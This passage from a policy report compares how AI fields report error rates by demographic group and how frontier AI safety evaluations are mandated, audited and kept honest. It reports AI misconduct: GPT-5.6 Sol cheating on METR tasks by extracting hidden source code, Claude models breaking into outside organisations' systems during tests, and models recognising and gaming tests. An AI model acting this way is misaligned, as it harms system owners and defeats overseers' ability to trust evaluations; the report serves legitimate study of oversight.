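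Toshiba, Idemia and ROC reduced all three ratios. SenseTime's rose, and the other four companies had mixed results. The federation did not match algorithms by accuracy, and it reported correlations with time, which could be strong even when a change was small, as long as it was consistent.

Still, the result counts against general progress as a complete explanation. All these companies produced highly accurate systems, and if accuracy reliably narrowed relative gaps, SenseTime's gap should have narrowed too. The result also weakens the benchmark explanation, because NIST published all eight companies' results in the same tables. Presumably the companies differed in how much they cared about those results. SenseTime is Chinese and may have had less to gain from impressing American buyers, but eight companies are too few to test that idea.

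Klare gave some direct evidence of the mechanism when he told the federation that NIST's evaluations had helped his company find differences between racial groups and take steps to reduce them. As an executive, he has an obvious interest in saying so, but his claim is specific and provides a kind of evidence that the trends alone can't.

An earlier comparison, VentureBeat's *NIST benchmarks show facial recognition technology still struggles to identify Black faces*, covered a much shorter period. It compared algorithms companies submitted in 2019 with ones NIST had tested by July 2020. Rank One, as ROC was then called, improved for every group. TrueFace's false match rate for Black women rose from between 1% and 1.5% to between 1.5% and 2%. NtechLab reduced false matches for white men and women, but its false match rate for Black men rose from just over 0.25% to nearly 0.5%. AnyVision and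 RealNetworks did better on Black women and worse on Black men.

NtechLab's algorithm clearly got better for some people and worse for others, which we would not expect from general progress. Companies had little time to respond to NIST's full report, because the later versions came no more than about seven months after it. But in 2018, Microsoft, IBM and Megvii had all released new gender classifiers within about the same time. Either face recognition is harder to fix than gender classification, or these vendors felt less pressure from a table on a government website than Microsoft had felt from a headline.

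The evidence so far shows that some developers reduced their relative gaps and others didn't, so the reduction was possible but not automatic. This is a weaker statement than Biometric Update's 2022 report that bias had decreased "as algorithm developers focus their efforts".

### Speech recognition: publicity without a standing test

Other kinds of AI faced different pressures, so comparing them gives a rough check on whether one pressure alone is enough. For speech recognition, the pressure was publicity. In 2020 Koenecke and colleagues at Stanford tested services from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 42 white and 73 Black speakers. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) summarises the results as an average of 19 errors per hundred words for white speakers and 35 for Black speakers, with more than 40 for Black men.

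Like *Gender Shades*, the study gave large competitors the same test and named them, and two of the companies were in both studies. But the gaps were similar at all five companies. If Raji and Buolamwini are right that companies act partly because a competitor might look better, companies should have less reason to act when they all do about equally badly.

Outside researchers have kept finding gaps between groups. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026) reviews several later studies. One, of four ethnic dialects in the Pacific Northwest, found the fewest errors for white speakers, followed by speakers of African American, Yakama and Chicano English. Another found the worst performance for women who spoke minority dialects. *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers* (2025), a research review, concludes that systematic disparities continue.

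Researchers have also tried to reduce these gaps. *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* (2023) describes training a classifier to detect African American English in recordings, then using it to choose data for measuring and reducing a speech recogniser's gap. So either the publicity or the underlying problem did attract technical effort.

It is much harder to say how far any one company has improved. The later audits used different speakers, dialects and recordings, and no vendor test like NIST's measures each new version. Amazon's service might have halved its gap since 2020 or not changed it at all. Speech recognition may also be harder than gender classification, which means choosing between two labels. A speech system has to learn grammar too, and systems often misread, for example, the African American English use of "be" for habitual actions.

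### Medical devices: recommendations without a requirement

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires results by group in drug trials, but its recommendations for AI medical devices have long gone further than its requirements. The FDA's website listed 903 such devices by the end of August 2024, according to *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*.

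*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* examined the public summaries of 168 devices authorised in 2024. Of these, 73 (43%) gave the sex of the patients in the data and 26 (15%) gave their race or ethnicity. Describing the patients is less demanding than reporting results by group. A manufacturer can disclose that a fifth of the patients in its data were Black without disclosing how often the device missed disease in them.

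*The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* collected 545 studies that validated commercial AI products for radiology. Of these, 392 reported the number of patients by age, sex or race, but only 83 (15%) reported the product's performance for any such group. Of those 83 studies, 77 also reported the number of patients by group.

In 315 studies, researchers counted patients by group but published no results for those groups. Missing labels, which held back face recognition for years, can't explain this. Small groups may explain some cases, since a result based on a dozen patients could mislead more than it informs. But age and sex usually divide patients into groups of a reasonable size, so it seems more likely that nobody insisted on results by group.

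In Japan, *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found that none of the approved products it examined reported performance by age, sex or ethnicity. Three of them (15%) did report results by make of scanner. One lung nodule detector, for example, found 65% of nodules on GE machines and 69% on Canon machines. The developers of these three products evidently knew how to break down results. The scanner results may have been published because hospitals want to know whether software works with the scanners they own.

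The missing results would matter to patients. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in the Diagnostic Performance of AI Systems*, a review of American research, found that several AI systems used in radiology and related diagnosis performed differently across racial and ethnic groups.

### Language models: a format without the results

In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed that developers publish a "model card" with each model, a short document describing its intended uses and its test results, including results by group. Many developers adopted the idea voluntarily, and model cards and the longer "system cards" have become a fairly standard part of a release.

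Results by group did not become standard with them. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) scored what developers published when they released 186 general-purpose models, most of them language models. A score of 0 means no evaluation, 1 a vague mention, 2 concrete results with little detail on the method, and 3 a full account. The paper scored performance differences between groups separately from bias, by which it means stereotypes and other harmful associations in a model's output. The table combines the paper's quarterly averages into yearly averages, weighted by the number of models.

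| Year of release | Models | Performance by group | Bias and stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.61 | 0.87 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| 2025, to September | 47 | 0.68 | 0.57 |

An average below 1 means that the typical release had at most a vague mention. The 47 models of 2025 scored a total of about 32 points for performance by group. A concrete result earns at least 2 points, so at most 16 of the 47 releases (34%) can have included one. The true number is lower if any of the rest earned a point for a vague mention.

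On performance by group, Cohere averaged 2.0, Google 1.33, OpenAI 1.18 and Anthropic 0.67. Ai2 and Hugging Face, which are known for publishing their models openly, both scored zero, so a general commitment to openness doesn't seem to be enough to score well.

Outside evaluators reported far more detail than developers, with average scores of 2.64 and 0.77 respectively across all the social impacts that Reuel and colleagues studied. The comparison somewhat overstates how thorough outside evaluators are, because the researchers found outside studies by searching for these topics. They scored only how fully each source reported an evaluation, not how good the evaluation was.

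In interviews, ten people from model developers gave reasons that would have been familiar to people working on face recognition a decade earlier. One said such evaluations are often run only if they help adoption, affect business metrics "or if regulation forces us". Another said corporate customers worry much less about differences in performance than about toxic output, which could embarrass them.

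### Whether one pressure is enough

| Field | Main pressure | Results by group | Known gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | Vendor test, buyers, audits, lawsuits | Every one-to-one algorithm in NIST's test | False positives about 23 times as common for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans (ten best algorithms, 2025) |
| Speech recognition | Academic audits and press | Occasional studies by outsiders | 35 errors per 100 words for Black speakers, 19 for white speakers (2020) |
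| Medical AI | A regulator's recommendations | 83 of 545 radiology validation studies | Differences by race in several systems |
| Language models | A voluntary format | At most 16 of 47 releases in 2025 | No agreed measure |

Of the four fields, only face recognition routinely has results published by group. The most obvious difference is that NIST, not the vendor, decides what to publish. In the other three fields, results appear when a developer chooses to release them or an academic finds the time and money to test a product. New York's hiring audits had a similar weakness because they left publication to the employer, even though a law required the audits.

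The evidence doesn't establish that a standing test is enough by itself. NIST's test depends on customers who look at the results, and public criticism may have prompted NIST to report results by group. Face recognition was under at least three pressures at once, and four fields are too few to determine which were necessary.

Some of the difference in reporting between the fields also comes from how hard the measurement is. A face comparison has one right answer, and visa photographs come with the sex, age and birthplace of the person shown. Language models do thousands of tasks for users whose race or sex the developer usually doesn't know. One interviewee told Reuel and colleagues that bias was "very contextual" and that there were no evaluations for it. Difficulty is least convincing as an excuse in radiology, where researchers often already had the demographic data.

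The comparison also covers how each field reports error rates by demographic group, not how large the differences between groups are. Face recognition has the best reporting of the four fields, but its false match rates still show very large relative differences between groups.

### Reporting after political support fell away

The change of US administration in January 2025 tested whether reporting by demographic group would survive without political backing. Federal rules requiring agencies to compare performance across groups were gone within months, but NIST, part of the Department of Commerce, kept publishing. It updated its guide to the search results by group in December 2025, Grother presented false match rates by country of birth in June 2026, and new one-to-one results followed in September.

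There are some signs that updates have slowed. NIST's summary page dates its one-to-one table of demographic results to March 2025, and the Federation of American Scientists still relied on that version in 2026. This could be an ordinary delay, and the federation mentions more recent data on somewhat different tasks.

Several things may have protected the work. Vendors advertise their results, so they have a reason to want the test to continue. The 2024 international standard requires two of the summary measures that NIST uses. NIST's wording may also have helped. In its guide, the agency prefers "demographic differential" to "bias" because "bias" means different things in different fields. It had adopted the technical term by 2019, well before "bias" became a political liability in Washington.

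Language model developers had no such protection. One developer told Reuel and colleagues in September 2025 that bias was not a priority "given the current political climate" and was "something we downplay". But the timing of the decline in bias reporting doesn't fit a purely political explanation. Average reporting fell mostly between 2023 and 2024 and reached 0.23 in the third quarter of 2024, before the presidential election. It rose to 1.09 in the third quarter of 2025, when the new administration was in office.

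Only 11 models came out in that last quarter, so a few thorough developers could account for the rise. But changes in who was releasing models can't explain the whole decline, because Reuel and colleagues also found a decline within individual companies. Meta, for example, reported bias evaluations in detail for its early OPT and Llama models but only vaguely for its most recent release. Politics probably gave developers another reason to drop work that few customers had asked for.

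NIST's record since January 2025 covers less than two years, and it depends on one agency's funding and photographs. If the government withdrew either, buyers would have no comparable results by demographic group for new algorithms, though vendors could keep advertising their old scores.

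## Getting dangerous-capability and propensity evaluations adopted

Frontier AI companies began testing their own models for dangerous abilities before any law required it. In September 2023, Anthropic adopted the first published policy linking such tests to safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the nonprofit evaluator METR, lists twelve developers with such a policy. Face recognition vendors were much slower to test for differences in error rates between demographic groups.

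So getting companies to test at all is a smaller problem for frontier AI. Getting results from someone independent of the developer is harder, and making a bad result change what the company does is harder still.

### What developers have to do in late 2026

In a typical policy, often called a frontier safety framework, a company names model abilities that would worry it, such as giving a novice serious help with a biological weapon. It says how it will test for them and promises extra safeguards if a model reaches a stated threshold. The company picks the thresholds, runs most of the tests and can rewrite the policy.

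California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, turned part of this into law. The largest developers must publish a framework and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose how far outsiders took part in them. A company that breaks its framework risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation. The law doesn't prescribe any particular test or set a result that would stop a release.

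New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains, it covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and developers of these models with revenues above $500 million a year must register with the state and publish a framework. All developers of such models must publish reports on them and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law. In November the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

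Neither state requires an annual outside audit. Illinois will be the first to require one, under an act its governor signed on 6 July 2026. The audits start only in January 2028, a year after the act takes effect, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The three laws are otherwise very similar. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that together they amount to a national standard, because developers will offer their models in those states as well as everywhere else.

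The European Union's AI Act goes further on testing. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and reduce any "systemic" risks. The Act's original timetable gave the European Commission power to fine developers from August 2026. Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Its signatories must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model. They must also bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. Meta declined to sign when the code came out.

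The US federal government relies on voluntary arrangements. In June, Executive Order 14409 (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026) directed agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities and a framework through which developers could give the government early access. It expressly rules out using these provisions to create a licensing requirement. In September, six companies signed a White House accord that President Trump called morally binding. They agreed to internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor and oversight by a board committee (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026).

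| Arrangement | Legally binding? | Main duty | Outside tester? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company frameworks | Only where a law enforces them | Whatever the company has promised | Optional |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Publish and follow a framework, summarise risk assessments | Optional, but must disclose |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Publish a framework and model reports, report incidents | Not required |
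| Illinois act | From January 2027 | Similar, with a yearly audit | Required from January 2028 |
| EU AI Act and code | The Act is, the code is not | Evaluate models and reduce systemic risks | Usually required by the code |
| Executive Order 14409 | Not on developers | Offer early access for up to 30 days | The government, if the developer agrees |
| White House accord | No | Four layers of controls | Promised |

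Britain's AI Security Institute also tests frontier models, often before release, but it depends on agreements with the developers.

### Naming companies without being able to test them

Buolamwini and Gebru, and later the ACLU, could test commercial services without asking permission. Some propensity evaluations are nearly as accessible, since anyone with an account can test a released model in a few thousand invented situations and count how often it lies.

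Dangerous capabilities are harder for outsiders to measure. If a released model refuses to answer a question about growing a pathogen, an outside tester still doesn't know what the model could do for someone who got round the refusal. To find out, the tester usually needs a version without the safeguards, and perhaps biologists and a laboratory. Only the developer can supply that version, unless the model's weights are public. For example, the US government didn't need DeepSeek's help to evaluate the Chinese company's models in 2025.

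Outsiders can still compare what companies have promised. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rates twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria, which cover how each company identifies, analyses, treats and governs risk. Like *Gender Shades*, it publicly compares named companies with their rivals. But a company could raise its score here by writing a better document, whereas the three companies in *Gender Shades* had to change their classifiers to improve their results.

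No vendor wants a high false match rate, but a high score on a hacking evaluation could serve as an advertisement, because a model that is very good at finding holes in software is valuable to companies that defend software. Publicly naming developers works better for evaluations of safeguards, or of propensities such as deceiving the user, where a high rate of failure or deception has no commercial upside.

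In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes another form of reputational pressure. When recruits joined because of a particular safety practice, he asked them to give that reason to the companies they had turned down. Once a few had done this, those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. This is plausible, because talented researchers are scarce enough to have some power over employers. But the evidence is one executive's recollection, and it concerns practices that recruits can see, whereas they can't easily tell whether a company's biological testing was thorough.

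### A neutral host and results people can compare

The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which tests frontier models for the US government, could already host a standing benchmark for frontier AI. It is part of NIST, the agency that runs the face recognition test. In late 2024, under an earlier name, CAISSI and its British counterpart published joint tests of one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model.

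The US centre for AI safety has since stopped publishing. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, reported that the centre had no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. One director lasted days and the next a few months. Staff had also begun reporting informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reported a plan to move three senior officials there. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the industry, while others think the arrangement could bring the centre prominence and money.

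NIST kept publishing face recognition results through the same change of administration, so being housed at NIST evidently isn't enough by itself to protect a test. One difference is that face recognition vendors would miss their published scores, which they use to win contracts. Frontier developers may have less use for a public table of dangerous capabilities, although OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

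The benchmark under Executive Order 14409 differs even more from NIST's model. It covers only hacking, not biological weapons or any propensities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered", and agencies share assessments with developers "as appropriate". The White House finished the accompanying voluntary framework in August but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

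Some of this secrecy has a good reason. A detailed account of which steps towards a pathogen a model can assist with, and which prompts got the answers, might help a criminal, while a table of false match rates would help little or not at all. A host could publish a score without the questions, much as NIST publishes error rates without the visa photographs, but even the score might reveal which model to steal or misuse. The case for secrecy is weaker for propensity results, because a model's rate of deception is useful to customers and hard to use for harm.

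Comparability is a problem even when companies publish everything. Suppose a model solves a given hacking task 20% of the time. If a tester allows one attempt, its score is 20%. If another tester allows ten independent attempts and counts any success, the score is:

1 − (1 − 0.2)^10 ≈ 0.89

The same model could look harmless in one company's report and alarming in another's if their tests differ in tools, time or computing power. NIST avoided this problem in face recognition by running every algorithm itself under the same rules. No public body now does the same for frontier models across companies.

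Car safety testing is a more demanding model, which the Associated Press story also describes. US government researchers crash cars with dummies inside, publish the data and set national safety standards. NIST also tests face recognition products and publishes the results, but its test has no standard that a product must meet.

### What buyers ask for

The FBI could require face recognition vendors to enter NIST's test as a condition of doing business. The US government is also a large customer for frontier models, but it has used its buying power for other ends. A July 2025 order directed agencies to buy only language models that prioritize accuracy, objectivity and ideological neutrality, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*.

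In a more striking case, recounted by the Council on Foreign Relations, Anthropic would not drop terms in its Pentagon contract that barred the use of its model for lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon, which wanted to use the model for "all lawful purposes", designated the company a supply-chain risk and turned to other vendors. The government's later terms also forbid a supplier to disable or materially change a system in use without the government's knowledge and approval. These terms concern control, not evaluation, but they show how much a big buyer can demand. The dispute also gives other developers a reason to think that caution can lose them a contract.

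A bank that deploys an AI agent has good reason to ask for propensity results, because it will suffer directly if the agent deletes its files or lies about finishing a task. It has much less reason to ask whether the model could help somebody else build a weapon, because nearly all of that harm would fall on people who are not its customers. Pressure from buyers should therefore carry over fairly well to propensity evaluations but poorly to dangerous-capability evaluations, unless the buyer is a government that has to deal with the consequences.

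Insurers might fill part of the gap because they pay for harm to third parties. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that governments buy frontier AI only from companies with explicit cover, and quickly decide whether insurers may exclude AI risks from their policies. It also recommends audit requirements in public contracts, strictest for uses such as health and defence. An insurer could then charge an untested developer more. However, insurers usually price a risk from past losses, which don't exist for an unprecedented catastrophe.

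### Subpoenas and a lawsuit

*The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that the FTC sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October 2026. A summary of that story, *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), says each subpoena is more than 50 pages long. The subpoenas request marketing materials and documents on security incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The agency also planned to send demands to outside AI organisations and to make executives testify.

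The request for marketing materials recalls the FTC's case against IntelliVision over advertising the company allegedly could not support. A frontier developer that advertises a model as safe or thoroughly tested could also have to produce its evidence. That gives companies a reason to keep good records of their evaluations, but also a reason to promise less, as IntelliVision's settlement did. State laws limit how far the largest developers can do this by requiring them to publish a framework.

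The FTC can act without a complaint from an injured customer, but private lawsuits generally need one. On 12 November 2026, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. "OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development" (Claims Journal, November 2026) reports that the nonprofits want to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

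The nonprofits will probably have difficulty showing an injury. Since 2004, private plaintiffs under California's main unfair competition law have had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging, and a catastrophe that hasn't happened can't have caused such a loss. The state's supreme court ruled in 2023 that an advocacy group can sometimes qualify by spending resources to counter a practice. That may help the nonprofits get a hearing, but they would still have to persuade a judge to stop an industry's research.

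The suit could also discourage openness, because if a court treats a company's published warning as evidence against it, the company's lawyers may advise it to publish fewer warnings and perhaps to run fewer tests that could produce one. British police had the same incentive until the Bridges judgment made ignorance a breach of their duty. The nearest equivalent for frontier developers is the AI Act's requirement to evaluate. The three American state laws mostly require a company to disclose its methods and keep its promises, so a company that promises less has fewer obligations to breach.

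Some frontier harms have identifiable victims. Mascellino notes that Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation, and that Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed testing incidents. The owners of those systems would be more conventional plaintiffs than Public Citizen, because they can give the date of the intrusion and possibly a repair bill. The White House accord calls for companies to prevent such access, so the incidents may already have influenced policy.

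### Rare harms, few companies and unreleased models

Face recognition made errors often enough to count. A frontier model's worst behaviour may be so rare that a reasonable test never produces it. If a tester runs n independent trials and sees no failures, the true failure rate could still, with 95% confidence, be as high as roughly:

upper limit ≈ 3 / n

Suppose a company tests a model on 10,000 tasks and catches no deception. The true rate could still be as high as 0.03%. If customers give the model 10 million tasks a day, it could deceive them up to 3,000 times daily, even assuming the test tasks resemble real ones. Dangerous capabilities have no meaningful rate, because the harm depends on whether somebody decides to use them. A company can therefore pass every test, or skip them, for years without anything visible going wrong. Williams's wrongful arrest gave Detroit a reason to change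 its rules. Waiting for an equivalent case in frontier AI is a much worse plan, because the harm could be far greater. New York's definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage.

NIST's 2019 report covered 99 developers, so a vendor that stayed out hurt mainly itself. Only a handful of companies build the most capable models, and if one refused to join a voluntary benchmark, the results would omit a large part of the field. Each company can therefore bargain hard over terms. But evaluators can feasibly examine five companies closely, which they could not have done with 99. On balance, the small number of companies seems to favour detailed inspection over a public league table.

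NIST's test also worked because vendors wanted to sell what it tested, or something similar. A developer may use its strongest model internally for months, for instance to write code or do research, and might never release it. Such a model has no customers to demand results and no public interface for auditors to query. Executive Order 14409 offers the government access for up to 30 days before a developer plans to release a model to other trusted partners, so the government may never get that access to a model that stays inside the company. SB 53 does somewhat better because it also requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the state doesn't run its own tests to check those assessments.

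### The case for auditing, and who picks the auditor

Brundage and colleagues propose frontier AI auditing, which they define as "rigorous third-party verification of frontier AI developers' safety and security claims", together with an evaluation of the company's systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors would do both with access to non-public information. Brundage and colleagues argue that publishing more isn't enough, because many details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret.

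Proponents of these audits point out that company accounts, consumer products and food supply chains all get more rigorous outside scrutiny than AI does. These comparisons help answer the objection that audits would leak secrets, because companies already show confidential material to financial auditors, possible buyers and the security testers they hire. The proposed audits would cover the whole organisation, including models it uses only internally, so they address unreleased models better than any test triggered by a product launch.

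The proposal grades audits on four assurance levels. The first is the best of current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI. The second, their near-term goal for the leading companies, uses more non-public information and relies less on what the company tells the auditor. The third and fourth are not yet feasible, but the fourth would let an auditor rule out significant deception by the company.

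The comparison with accounting is weaker in other respects. Financial auditors check accounts against detailed rules that took decades to develop, for investors who could lose money if the accounts are wrong. Frontier auditors have no agreed limit for how much help a model may give a would-be attacker. Several of the paper's many contributors also work for organisations that assess AI models, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would presumably get more work if auditing spread. This interest doesn't make the argument wrong, and contributors did not have to endorse every claim.

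A different worry among scholars of algorithmic audits is that the company being audited usually picks and pays the auditor, as employers do under New York's hiring law. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) surveyed audits in finance, environmental protection and health, and concluded that audits are unlikely to make anyone accountable unless the institutions around them are well designed.

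The best evidence comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a field experiment on factory pollution in Gujarat, India. Plants normally chose and paid their own auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a random half of the plants, the researchers had auditors assigned at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had some readings rechecked. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant, and the plants then polluted less. Frontier AI lacks the legal limit and the large supply of auditors that made this design workable, but even a few auditors could be paid from a central pool.

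Brundage and colleagues share much of this concern. They want auditors to disclose their financial ties, and they want standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry. They also recommend urgent work on other ways to pay auditors, and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the board that Congress created after the Enron scandal to oversee accountants. The rules adopted so far are less careful. Under the Illinois act, as Skadden describes it, developers hire the auditor themselves, and the White House accord leaves implementation to the companies.

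### Amodei's proposals and their critics

The most prominent call for compulsory testing comes from Amodei, who heads a company that would be subject to it. In June 2026 he argued that it was time to go beyond transparency and regulate frontier models somewhat like aircraft, with technical tests, audits and the power to block or reverse a release that doesn't meet high safety standards. Failing a test would then have consequences, which it did not in NIST's benchmark or the British police's laboratory test.

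Amodei's November essay sets out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. Under this outline, the government could block risky training, and developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. Anthropic has voluntarily started on some of the measures, including embedded evaluators.

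David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, called the November plan "regulatory capture", which means an industry shaping regulation to serve itself (Axios, "AI leaders beg", December 2026). Compulsory testing has fixed costs that a rich company can absorb more easily than a newcomer. A uniform speed limit on AI development could also preserve the leader's advantage, and Karpf (2026) observes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is currently winning the race.

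The charge is more persuasive about the speed limit than about testing. New York's law puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and a federal law could exempt small companies in a similar way. A rule that let the government block a release would also expose Anthropic to large losses if its model failed. Amodei says the company has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Outsiders can't easily check how much it gave up, and a badly written rule could protect incumbents even if the motive behind it were honest.

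Karpf also doubts that Amodei should set the terms, but for a different reason. He agrees that commercial competition can make AI more dangerous and that regulation can change companies' incentives, but he questions whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. For someone who shares that doubt, the remedy for regulatory capture is a regulator with its own testers and standards, and the problems at CAISI matter more than Anthropic's intentions.

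A third position, taken by the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), is that regulation should start with mandatory disclosure, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. This argument has some force while testers still disagree about methods. A law that fixed today's tests might require companies to keep running them long after all models passed or all failed. But New York's hiring law and NIST's early reports both suggest that disclosure without a limit on acceptable results leaves the hardest decision, whether a result is good enough, to whoever runs the system.

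Congress does not seem close to any of these. In December, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described a chilly reception for the proposals outside Anthropic. Even the June executive order, which requires nothing of developers, is weaker than an earlier draft. The draft proposed 90 days of government access before release, and the signed order cut this to 30 after objections from the industry and from Sacks, according to PPC Land. Fortune (2026) reported that Trump had cancelled the earlier signing because he did not want to endanger America's lead over China.

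Federal legislation could also weaken the existing duties. A bipartisan draft from June would create a national framework and temporarily override certain state AI laws (Pillsbury, 2026). Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* accepts that federal law should override state law on the specific safety functions it covers, but calls for the federal law to require at least one qualified independent evaluator. If Congress overrode the state laws before January 2028 without including such a requirement, the first American mandate for outside audits of frontier developers would end before any audit had been done under it.

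## Keeping those evaluations honest

A developer that has to evaluate its models, whether under the EU's AI Act or its own policy, may still choose the questions, the scoring rule, the version of the model and how hard to test it. Any of these choices can make a model look safer than it is, even if every published number is accurate. Most of the resulting problems also came up in face recognition, and several of the remedies carry over. But a frontier model can sometimes recognise that it is being tested and behave differently as a result, which no face recognition algorithm is known to have done.

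### Training to the test

A face recognition vendor could tune its product to a public set of photographs, but frontier developers have more ways to fit a test. Benchmark questions can end up in their training data, and developers can train a model on scenarios much like those in a test until its score improves. Outsiders have trouble detecting either. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that companies report results on tests of whether their models behave as intended, but that it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game those tests.

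The usual remedy is to keep the test set private, as NIST does. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a Google benchmark, has 544 questions, of which 112 are public and 432 are private. Critics can use the public questions to judge whether the test is fair. If a model scores much higher on the public questions than on the private ones, its training data may well have included the public ones.

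Keeping test questions secret is harder for evaluators of frontier models than for NIST, which runs vendors' software itself. Most frontier models run on the developer's own servers, so the developer receives each question when a tester asks it. It helps if the developer promises not to store the questions and if the evaluator replaces them regularly. It also matters who holds the private set. Kelly and colleagues rank Google's models along with others, so rivals have to trust that Google's model developers can't see the other 432 questions. An evaluator that builds no models would avoid that problem.

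### Deciding which answers count

IBM reported a much lower error rate than outside auditors found, because it counted only the answers its classifier was most confident about. The scoring rule mattered even more when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR scored such attempts:

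| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

METR's standard rule counts cheating as failure, but it did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

Counting cheating as failure makes sense for an employer who wants honest work. It is less cautious in a test for dangerous capabilities, because a model that finds hidden files has shown a skill useful in cyberattacks. A developer that can choose the scoring rule after the test could use the lower score to argue that its model is harmless, or the higher one to advertise it. Fixing the rule before the test prevents this. Since nobody can foresee every trick, testers can also do what METR did and publish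 the result under each plausible rule.

### Testing one version and using another

The algorithms in NIST's test are prototypes that vendors may never sell, and the Home Office was searching faces with software several versions old. A frontier model can differ from the tested one even on the day of release, because a developer can run it with or without safeguards, with different instructions and tools, and with more or less time to reason. OpenAI gave METR both the final GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, presumably without its safeguards. Testing without safeguards gives a better idea of what someone who stole the model could do with it, while testing with them gives a better idea of what ordinary customers could do.

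Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers the four cases in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking tests. As is standard in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released models. The incidents are therefore good evidence of what the models may do without those safeguards, but weaker evidence about the versions customers use.

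Even a test of the right version can miss problems if it doesn't resemble the work the model does. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that the company's pre-deployment evaluations had not caught. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new evaluations.

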